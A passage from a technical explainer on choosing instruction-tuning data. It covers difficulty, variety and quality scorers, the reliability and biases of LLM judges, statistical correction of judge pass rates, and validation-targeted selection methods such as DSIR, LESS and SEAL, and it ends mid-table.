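Fu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in IFD. One is that it gives every response token equal weight, although many tokens depend very little on the request. After the words "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the question was. They measure the effect of the request on token $t$ as:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

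The perplexity form of IFD is then $e^{-\bar\Delta}$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of $\Delta_t$ over the response. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the request changed the log-probability of about 22% of tokens in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca by at most 0.01. T-SHIRT ranks all tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of $\Delta_t$, keeps the top 50% or 75%, and averages only over those.

Suppose two responses have four tokens each. In the first, $\Delta_t$ is 0.3 for every token. In the second, it is 1.2 for one token and 0 for the other three. Both average 0.3, so both have an IFD of $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$. If T-SHIRT excludes the three zeros, the second response's score falls to $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$, while the first one's stays at 0.74.

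The other weakness is that small changes in wording can have a large effect on the score. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in a request to find the average of four whole numbers, the IFD dropped sharply. T-SHIRT therefore scores 30 slightly altered versions of each example, which it makes by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. To select 1,000 examples, it first takes the 2,000 whose altered versions have the highest average score, then keeps the 1,000 of those whose scores vary least.

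Fu and colleagues selected 5% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca with several methods and trained two base models on each selection. The table shows average scores across eight tests.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| Highest IFD | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| T-SHIRT, 75% of tokens | 47.7 | 57.5 |

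Selecting the longest responses worked as well as selecting those with the highest IFD, as we would expect if IFD partly measures length. T-SHIRT beat both by 0.6 to 0.9 points, but confirming gaps this small requires repeated training runs.

Beating the full dataset is also weak evidence that a scorer works, because training these models on less of this data often helped even when the examples were chosen at random. On Llama, a random 5% did slightly better than the full dataset. On Qwen2.5, it did worse overall, but only because of GSM8K, where it scored 33.1 and the full dataset scored 77.1. Across the other seven tests, the random 5% averaged 52.1, compared with 49.0 for the full dataset.

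### Variety across a dataset

Scoring examples one at a time can fill a selection with near-copies of the same good example. Measures of variety apply to the dataset as a whole. The simplest one counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Two copies of "the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" contain ten two-word runs, of which five are different, so distinct-2 is 0.5. If one copy names Dar es Salaam instead, eight of twelve runs are different and the score rises to 0.67, even though the dataset now contains a false statement. The measure also counts a paraphrase as new material. It tends to fall as a dataset grows and common phrases recur, so researchers should compare samples of equal size.

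The Vendi score measures variety through similarity instead of exact wording. For $n$ examples, a researcher fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair, usually computed from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Each example has a similarity of 1 with itself. With $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ as the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

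Terms with $\lambda_i = 0$ count as zero. The result is an effective number of different examples:

- For two identical examples, every entry of $K$ is 1. The eigenvalues of $K/2$ are 1 and 0, so the score is $e^0 = 1$.
- For two unrelated examples, $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is $e^{\log 2} = 2$.
- For two examples with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

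Two unrelated pieces of nonsense also score 2. The score depends on the similarity measure, too. A full similarity matrix for Tülu 3 would have about 880 billion entries, but when the similarity is a dot product of embeddings, a much smaller matrix with one row per embedding dimension gives the same result.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, combine variety with a quality score. Their method, whose name refers to maximising information gain, begins by giving each example topic labels and a quality score $s_i$. Leaving out one step, the value of a dataset $D$ is:

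$$E(D) = \sum_k \phi\left(\sum_{i \in D} s_i v_{ik}\right), \qquad \phi(z) = z^{0.8}$$

Here $v_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. Because $\phi$ flattens as its input grows, each further example with the same label adds less. The method adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever has the largest estimated gain. Suppose the selection contains one algebra example with a quality score of 1. A second, equally good algebra example would add $2^{0.8} - 1 = 0.74$. A first cookery example with a quality score of 0.7 would add $0.7^{0.8} = 0.75$, so the method would choose the cookery example. The omitted step passes part of each example's value to related labels, so that "algebra" and "mathematics" don't count as entirely separate topics.

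Llama-3.1-8B had an overall average of 55.3 on nine tests when trained on 50,000 examples that MIG selected from Tülu 3's 939,000, compared with 53.6 for the full dataset and 51.8 for a random selection. The advantage over the full dataset came from three tests graded by judge models, where the average rose from 38.4 to 43.0. On the other six tests, the average fell from 68.8 to 67.6, and the GSM8K score fell from 83.4 to 72.0. Chen and colleagues chose the number of labels and the shape of $\phi$ by comparing scores on these tests, so MIG's lead over other methods may be smaller on new tests.

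Selecting by IFD gave an average of 51.1 in the same experiment, slightly below random selection. So its advantage on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca did not carry over to the larger and more varied Tülu 3.

### Combining difficulty, quality and variety

Selecting only for difficulty can favour broken examples, selecting only for quality can favour easy ones, and selecting only for variety can favour oddities. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, use all three in one procedure:

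1. A classifier sorts requests into seven categories, such as maths, coding and factual questions.
2. A difficulty scorer estimates how likely an average model is to fail on the example.
3. A quality scorer suited to the category grades the response.
4. The two scores, rescaled to a common range, are multiplied to give $p_i = f_i \cdot q_i$, where $f_i$ is difficulty and $q_i$ is quality.
5. Each category has a fixed quota. Within it, the program groups similar examples into as many clusters as the quota requires, and takes the example with the highest $p_i$ from each.
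6. It skips clusters whose best example scores too low, and fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring examples left in the category.

Multiplying difficulty by quality penalises an example that is weak in either. An example with a difficulty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.25.

To train the difficulty scorer, Mirza and colleagues recorded how well 18 language models did on about 20,000 questions and tasks. They removed items on which every model scored zero, because many of those probably had faulty reference answers, which can produce the same pattern of failures as a hard question. They also avoided the existing complexity scorer from DEITA, because its scores rose strongly with the length of the request.

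They selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and fine-tuned five base models. The full procedure gave larger average gains across the models and 13 tests than random selection, selecting the longest responses, DEITA or training on the whole pool, although the whole pool did better for two of the five models. The full procedure also did better than ranking by $p_i$ alone, so the quotas and clusters contributed to the result. On Mistral-7B, training on 50,000 selected examples gave better results than training on the whole pool.

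The procedure did not help when the pool was unbalanced. Mirza and colleagues built a pool of 366,000 examples, nearly all from two categories, and used the procedure to select 25,000. The quotas restored the balance between categories, but the trained model did no better than one trained on a random selection. When a category has few examples, filling its quota can require accepting weak ones. They tested only one such pool, so other kinds of imbalance might give different results.

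### The fluent wrong answer

We can check whether any of these scorers detects a factual error by comparing the fluent wrong answer in the constructed set (example 2) with a true sentence of the same length: "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, a planned city in the centre of the country and home to its parliament." The losses below are invented, assuming that the scoring model assigns Dar es Salaam a slightly higher probability than Dodoma.

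| Measure | "Dodoma." | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Average loss with request | 0.59 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average loss without request | 3.84 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Perplexity with request | 1.80 | 3.67 | 3.32 |
| IFD, ratio of losses | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| IFD, ratio of perplexities | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Length doesn't distinguish the two sentences, and selecting for low perplexity favors the false one. IFD scores them almost the same because both begin by restating the question. The request makes those opening words easier to predict, but it barely helps predict the city once the response has reached "The capital of Tanzania is". For the same reason, T-SHIRT may ignore the city's name as uninformative, even though the error is there.

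Scoring for variety can make matters worse by giving the false sentence a higher score than a copy of the true one. If a dataset already contains the true sentence, adding a second copy leaves the Vendi score of the pair at 1. Adding the false sentence instead, with a similarity of 0.95, raises it to 1.12. In MIG, both sentences would probably have the same topic labels, so only the quality score could distinguish them.

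The same is true of stratified selective sampling, because both sentences answer the same request and should be about equally difficult. Mirza and colleagues have scorers that check steps in maths and review code, but none that checks facts. For factual questions, they use DEITA's quality scorer, a language model trained on ChatGPT's grades, which doesn't have reference answers.

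## Judging a response without a trusted reference answer

When researchers test a model, they compare its responses with an answer key. A fine-tuning dataset has no separate key, because the response in each example is itself supposed to be the right answer. Grading the responses against themselves would give every example full marks, including the sentence that names Dar es Salaam as the capital. Checking a response therefore requires a second source of truth, and what is available depends on the request:

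- A program can check some answers by rule, for instance by comparing the result of a maths problem with a known value or by running code on tests.
- An expert could check others, such as an explanation of an accounting standard, but this takes time and money.
- Open-ended requests, such as what to pack for a day's walk, have many good responses, and careful readers may disagree about which is best.

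Expert questions can be partly open-ended. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam essay that two examiners judged differently. One faulted it for omitting the decisive section of the law, while the other thought the section was implicit in the reasoning and that the reasoning supported the conclusion.

### Checking by rule

To check a maths response, a program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 matches 1/2, and compares it with the known result. If nobody knows the result, the program can sometimes test the answer directly, for example by substituting a proposed value of $x$ into the equation. This is much easier than solving the equation.

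A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct solution. Two mistakes can cancel out, and fine-tuning would then teach the model the faulty steps along with the right number.

For code, a program can run the response on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. This only catches errors that the inputs expose. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 1900. If a language model wrote the tests, some of them may also be wrong and reject correct code.

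### Grading with a judge model

For everything else, the cheapest substitute for a reference is a judge model. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt containing the request, the response, the criterion (such as accuracy or helpfulness) and a grading scale.
2. Have the judge write out its reasoning and then a grade.
3. Repeat this several times and take the most common grade, since a single attempt may be a fluke.
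4. Keep the examples whose grade reaches a chosen threshold.

*AlpaGasus* (2023), by Lichang Chen and colleagues, was an early and influential use of this approach. They had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated the responses of a model fine-tuned on this subset higher than those of a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. But language models both selected the data and graded the results, so the experiment doesn't establish that the selected responses were accurate.

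More detailed criteria can bring a judge's grades closer to an expert's. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.204 when the judge had a general prompt and 0.627 when it had a structured rubric, a list of specific points to check. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general prompt, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

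Comparing two responses may work better still. For Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench*, researchers generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality and had the same attorneys assess them both by direct comparison and with rubrics. The comparisons matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, versus 0.150 for the rubric scores, which took more than twice as long. Snorkel AI, which sells data services, reports the same pattern for judge models. However, a fine-tuning dataset usually has only one response per request, so someone would have to produce a second for comparison, and the better of the two may still be wrong.

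### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens when a judge grades responses to questions it can't answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Six models answered all the questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. They marked a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

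Five of the six models then served as judges. They graded with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the people using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because two graders who each pass a random 90% of responses will agree 82% of the time. In *DRBench* (2025), a test of research assistants, a judge and human annotators agreed on 91.3% of 264 decisions, but kappa was only 0.683, which implies that $p_e$ was about 73%.

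Human-written references improved the agreement of every judge that Krumdick and colleagues tested. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a human-written reference could grade better than the much stronger GPT-4o without one. The effect was largest on questions the judge couldn't answer. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect response using its own answer as the reference, kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly, which included about a third of the finance questions.

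A judge used to filter training data is least reliable on hard questions, and the model that wrote the dataset is also most likely to have made mistakes on them. A method that selects difficult examples will pick more of these questions.

A reference helps only if it is correct, as a further comparison shows. It covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with human graders |
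|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the top two rows overlap, so it may be enough for people to check references that a model has written. Skipping the check is risky, because Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions.

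Grading against a correct reference can be very accurate when the answers are short. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers to factual questions agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time. Longer answers are harder to grade. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests responses to questions about statutes, gave its judge the official answers. The judge agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all its errors it rejected answers the raters had accepted. Some of these answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge.

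Automatic grading without a reference answer has had mixed results. In *BizSage* (2026), GPT-4o graded 100 pieces of business research, and its scores had a rank correlation above 0.75 with the average scores of five experts. The sample covered the full range of quality, which makes it easier to get the order roughly right. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that automatic grades for a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades.

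Newer judge models should be able to answer more of the questions they grade, but they can still be too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, GPT-5.4 graded the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from human raters, and agreement was low (kappa = 0.144). Agreement was higher (kappa = 0.400) on whether the answers were grounded in the source text, which GPT-5.4 could read.

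JudgeBench tests whether judges can pick the correct response from a pair, using questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The same model writes both responses, so style offers few clues about which is correct. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. In January 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page on the score-tracking site Wizwand, listed DeepSeek-V3 first with 84.2% and the older Qwen2.5-32B with 60.4%. These scores are secondhand, and the list contains only open-weight models, so it doesn't show what the strongest judges can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page, which covers 19 systems on 350 pairs, still marks the benchmark as unsaturated.

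### Trained scorers and reward models

Having a large judge model grade a million examples is expensive, so some researchers train a smaller model to imitate its grades. Deita-Quality, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) by Wei Liu and colleagues, is a well-known example. They built it as follows:

1. ChatGPT rewrote the responses in a small set of examples several times, adding depth and detail to make each version better than the last.
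2. ChatGPT graded all the versions of a response side by side, from 1 to 6. Grading them together makes small differences easier to see.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model to predict the grade from the request and response.

To score a new example, the program reads the probability that the model gives to each grade and takes the average:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\, p(k)$$

If the probabilities of grades 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is the probability-weighted average, 4.6. Using the average distinguishes responses more finely than using only the most likely grade.

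The scorer can learn only what is in ChatGPT's grades. The rewritten responses that were meant to be higher quality were also more detailed, so the scorer may score responses higher for being detailed, much as a length scorer favors longer ones.

Training a judge on people's grades doesn't remove this kind of problem, because the judge inherits the biases and inconsistencies of the people who labelled its data, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. Trained judges may also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they remain reliable on responses from newer models and on unfamiliar questions. This matters for Deita-Quality, which was trained on responses written in 2023.

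A reward model learns from comparisons instead of grades. People, or sometimes other models, choose the better of two responses to the same request, and training adjusts the scores $r$ to make these choices probable:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two responses to the same request score 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is 0.82. Adding 10 to both scores wouldn't change that probability, so training on comparisons doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same thing for a maths problem as for a poem. Scores need to be comparable in this way when a filter keeps every example above a fixed score, but not when choosing the best of several responses to one request.

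Krumdick and colleagues also tested five leading reward models, without a reference answer, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Some did no better than simple formulas that count how many words a response shares with the expert's answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder successor to the standard test of reward models. Most of its items require a model to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

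### Length, style and order

Judges can be biased towards longer responses, responses in their own style, and whichever response comes first. None of the available remedies for these biases provides the judge with the right answer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the judge's preference for longer answers in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. When they told a GPT-4 model to be brief or wordy, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from the two systems, the request and the difference in length, then recalculated the win rate as if the lengths were equal. The corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

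This adjustment works on averages over hundreds of comparisons and can't correct the grade of a single training example. When selecting data, a researcher can instead rank examples only against others of similar length. That prevents long responses from filling the selection, but it also removes any advantage a longer response earns by being more complete.

An earlier version of *No Free Labels* found that, on average, judges marked incorrect responses as correct more often when they had written those responses themselves. The difference was largest when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. A human-written reference reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

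The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the data. For example, GPT-4o wrote many of the responses in Tülu 3, so it would be a poor choice to grade that dataset. A judge from another developer could still favour GPT-4o's style if that developer trained it on GPT-4o's output.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and for most of the others it favoured whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. This stops order from deciding the winner, but it can leave many pairs undecided, and it doesn't correct a judge that picks the wrong answer both times. Grading one response at a time avoids order bias altogether.

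### Agreement between models

A panel of judges might be trustworthy even when a single judge isn't. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, found that a panel of models was better than a single model. A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of responses. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). Now suppose half of each judge's errors are shared, so all three misjudge the same 10% of responses. On the remaining responses, each judge errs independently one time in nine, which keeps its overall error rate at 20%.

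| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

When judges share the same errors, their unanimous verdict is about nine times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. Adding more judges wouldn't bring the error rate below 10%, because the same responses would mislead them too. Shared errors are likely because developers train their models on much of the same text, including its common misconceptions, and often on one another's output.

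Three judge models all gave the same grade to the Thai essay that divided the two examiners, but their agreement doesn't settle whether omitting the section mattered. Huidrom and Belz (2025) studied a similar situation on a larger scale. They had several judge methods grade the material from human evaluations that had been run twice with contradictory results. The methods agreed strongly with one another and with one of the two runs. Huidrom and Belz suggest using such agreement to check which human result is sound. This is reasonable if the judges' errors are mostly independent, but a shared bias would produce the same pattern.

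Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, use many models to select training data. They started with a public collection in which 19 models had answered each request and three reward models had scored the answers. They calculate three measures for each request:

- Difficulty is the average score with its sign reversed, so requests that most models answer badly rank highest.
- Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do well and others badly.
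- Stability is high when larger models do better than smaller ones from the same family. It is the average rank correlation between size and score across five families.

Suppose four models score 9, 8, 9 and 8 on one request, and 9, 3, 8 and 2 on another. The average falls from 8.5 to 5.5 and the variance rises from 0.25 to 9.25, so the second request ranks higher on both difficulty and separability.

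The method rescales the three measures and adds them, giving stability double weight. It groups similar requests into ten clusters and takes equal numbers of high-ranking requests from each, for a total of 1,000. It then pairs each request with the response that the reward model scored highest. Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.13 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on these responses, compared with 4.61 after training on randomly chosen responses to requests selected in the same way.

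The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 7.10 on MT-Bench after training on CrowdSelect's data and 6.36 after training on 1,000 random examples. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B did not improve on MT-Bench, scoring 7.14 before training and 7.13 after, but it gained 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, another test.

These results don't show that the chosen responses are correct. A request can look difficult because it is hard or badly worded, or because the reward models give a popular wrong answer a higher score than the right one. The researchers acknowledge that reward-model biases may affect the selection.

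The test scores also come from a judge, DeepSeek-V3, whose grades were within one step of human researchers' grades about 80% of the time. On Arena-Hard's five-step scale, two people choosing grades at random would be that close 52% of the time.

### Human review

A human reviewer can look things up and notice when a question is faulty. To get labels that can serve as a trusted reference, researchers should:

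1. Write down what counts as a good response, including how to treat a response that is partly right.
2. Draw the examples at random from the dataset.
3. Have at least two qualified people label each one without seeing a judge's grade or each other's labels.
4. Let them answer "not sure".
5. Report how often they agreed and how disagreements were settled.

Hiding the judge's grade from human labelers matters because labels from people who have already seen it would make the judge look more accurate than it is. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

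Experts working carefully still disagree, even when they have reference answers. In *No Free Labels*, all three graders gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of responses. One grader marked GPT-4o's explanation of how to calculate a two-stock portfolio's standard deviation as incorrect and the other two were unsure, although the formula is in any finance textbook. *No Free Labels* excluded the 14% of cases without a clear verdict, which is sensible for comparing judges but probably makes all of them look better than they would on a full dataset.

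Reviewing a whole dataset this way is rarely practical. If two people each spent ten minutes on every response, checking all 939,344 examples in Tülu 3 would take more than 300,000 hours of combined work. Checking 300 examples would take 100 hours.

### Correcting a judge with a checked sample

A small checked sample can correct a judge's pass rate for the whole dataset. Suppose that a judge passes 80% of responses. On a sample checked by people, it passes 95% of the good responses and 30% of the bad ones. If the true share of good responses is $\theta$, then:

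$$0.80 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.30\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving this gives $\theta = 0.50 / 0.65 \approx 0.77$. In general, with $\hat p$ as the judge's pass rate, $q_1$ as the share of good responses it passes and $q_0$ as the share of bad responses it rejects:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. For 1,000 responses, the example works out as follows:

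| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Bad responses | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The correction estimates how many responses are good but doesn't identify which ones. Keeping only the responses that pass would reduce the share of bad ones from 23% to about 9%.

Uncorrected judge pass rates also make datasets look more alike than they are. If only 50% of another dataset's responses were good, the same judge would pass 62.5% of that dataset's responses. The judge's pass rates for the two datasets would differ by only 17.5 points, although the true gap would be 27 points.

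Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge passed 62.1% of answers, while human raters accepted 72.0%. The judge passed 85% of the good answers and rejected 96.8% of the bad ones. Putting these rates into the formula recovers the 72%, but this only confirms the arithmetic, since the rates come from the same answers.

The estimate is only as precise as the two rates. If the judge has graded so many responses that its pass rate is almost exact, the margin of error for a random sample of $m$ checked responses is approximately:

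$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0) + \theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m\,(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}}$$

In the example, 100 checks give a margin of about 9 points either way. A margin of 5 points requires about 310 checks, roughly 240 of them on good responses and 70 on bad ones. People could reach the same margin with 273 checks by counting the good responses in the sample and ignoring the judge. Using the judge this way makes the estimate less precise because the formula uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not the share of good responses.

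Another correction uses that information by taking the judge's pass rate and adding the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the checked sample. Here the judge passes 3.1 percentage points more of the sample than the people do, so the estimate is again 80 − 3.1 ≈ 77%. By the same kind of calculation, this method needs only about 165 checks for a margin of 5 points.

The difference method requires a random sample from the dataset being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it gives biased results when the checked sample has a different share of good responses than that dataset. In the dataset where half the responses are good, subtracting the old difference of 3.1 points from the pass rate of 62.5% would give 59%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. The Rogan–Gladen formula is therefore better suited to a sample checked earlier on different data.

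Reusing an old sample with the Rogan–Gladen formula still assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose a new dataset also has 77% good responses, but its bad ones are more fluent and the judge passes 45% of them. The judge's pass rate would be 83%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 82% instead of 77%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify using the same error rates for different models, and to report the rates with confidence intervals.

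A better judge greatly reduces the number of checks needed. One that passed 98% of good responses and rejected 90% of bad ones would need about 70 checks for a 5-point margin with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses, Lee and colleagues' results imply that the formula can beat human checks alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human checks alone, but on the AlpacaEval benchmark GPT-4.1-mini was.

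A judge's error rates can also vary within a dataset. If a judge is more lenient towards long responses, Lee and colleagues recommend estimating its error rates separately for each length group, correcting each group's result and then averaging the results. Each group needs enough checked responses, so using four groups could require several times as many checks as using one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another estimator that can allow for differences in error rates within a dataset.

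All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. That is reasonable for questions about capital cities and most accounting questions, but less so for open-ended requests. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), judges given one evaluator's past scores matched that evaluator better than judges given a mixture of several people's scores. For such requests, a corrected pass rate estimates what share of responses a particular group of reviewers would accept, and a different group might accept more or fewer.

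## Choosing a validation set and scoring data against it

People can carefully check only a small part of a large dataset, so several methods use a small, trusted validation set as a target. They score every other example by whether training on it would bring the model closer to that target. The Distributional Alignment Score applies the same idea to whole datasets. All of these scores measure agreement with the target, so changing the target can reverse them.

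### Matching word statistics

The quickest comparison looks only at vocabulary. Data selection via importance resampling (DSIR), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts how often each n-gram occurs in the target and in the pool of candidate data. It then gives each example $x$ an importance weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{\hat p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = \prod_{g \in x} \frac{\hat p_{\text{target}}(g)}{\hat p_{\text{pool}}(g)}$$

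The product runs over the n-grams $g$ in the example. Suppose "doctor" makes up 0.4% of the words in a medical target and 0.1% of those in the pool, while "dose" makes up 0.1% of the target and 0.2% of the pool. Each "doctor" in an example multiplies its weight by 4, and each "dose" multiplies it by 0.5. The program then draws examples at random, and those with higher weights are more likely to be drawn.

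DSIR is fast because it needs no language model, but word counts can't capture what a response advises. "You should call a doctor and should not double the dose" has the same word counts as "You should double the dose and should not call a doctor". Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps only a little, because seven of the ten pairs in each sentence also occur in the other.

### Matching gradients

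LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search) compares the effects of training instead. The gradient of an example's loss has one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ is the example's gradient. If $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the average loss on the target, the target loss falls by approximately:

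$$s_i = \eta\,\langle g_{\text{val}}, g_i \rangle$$

The brackets mean that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The table shows this calculation for an invented model with two parameters, a target gradient of (2, 1) and a step size of 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Estimated change in target loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.3 | 0.95 |
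| B | (4, −1) | −0.7 | 0.76 |
| C | (−1, 1) | +0.1 | −0.32 |

B has the largest predicted fall in validation loss, mainly because its gradient is large. LESS ranks examples by cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size, so A ranks first. Without this, it would favour short responses, which tend to have large gradients. To save memory, LESS compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers before comparing them. The same calculation can trace a rise in a model's safety loss back to particular training examples.

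Unlike word counts, gradients depend on word order and on what the model has already learned. They also take a lot of computation, since the program must calculate one for every example in the pool. Because LESS scores each example separately, ten copies of A would all rank first. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) partly addresses this by subtracting a correction that grows when an example pushes the model in the same direction as the pool as a whole.

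### Bilevel selection

A gradient score estimates the effect of one small step. Bilevel selection instead looks for the weights that would give the best result after training. Each of the $N$ pool examples gets an adjustable number $\omega_i$, which a softmax function turns into a positive weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, with all the weights adding up to 1. In the version by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, the problem is:

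$$\min_{\omega}\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where } \theta^* \text{ minimises } \sum_{i} \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The right-hand part defines $\theta^*$ as the model trained on the weighted pool, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on pool example $i$. The left-hand part gives the weights that minimize this model's average loss $L_{\text{val}}$ on the target examples.

Earlier systems such as GLISTER and RETRIEVE also selected data by validation loss. However, a method called "bilevel" may not use a trusted target. *BRIEF*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, describes a "bi-level" method that looks for a small subset whose gradients match those of the full pool, so it would tend to preserve the pool's errors too.

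Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every set of weights. SEAL therefore updates the model and the weights together. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws one target example and one pool example.
2. It adjusts the model to lower its loss on both, with the pool example's current weight determining how much that example counts.
3. It adjusts the weights according to the model's loss on the pool example.

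Averaged over the pool, with constants absorbed into the step size $\alpha$, the third step is:

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i - \alpha\,\sigma_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell), \qquad \bar\ell = \sum_j \sigma_j \ell_j$$

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, equal weights and a step size of 1. The weighted average loss is 0.9.

| Example | Loss | Old weight | Change in $\omega$ | New weight |
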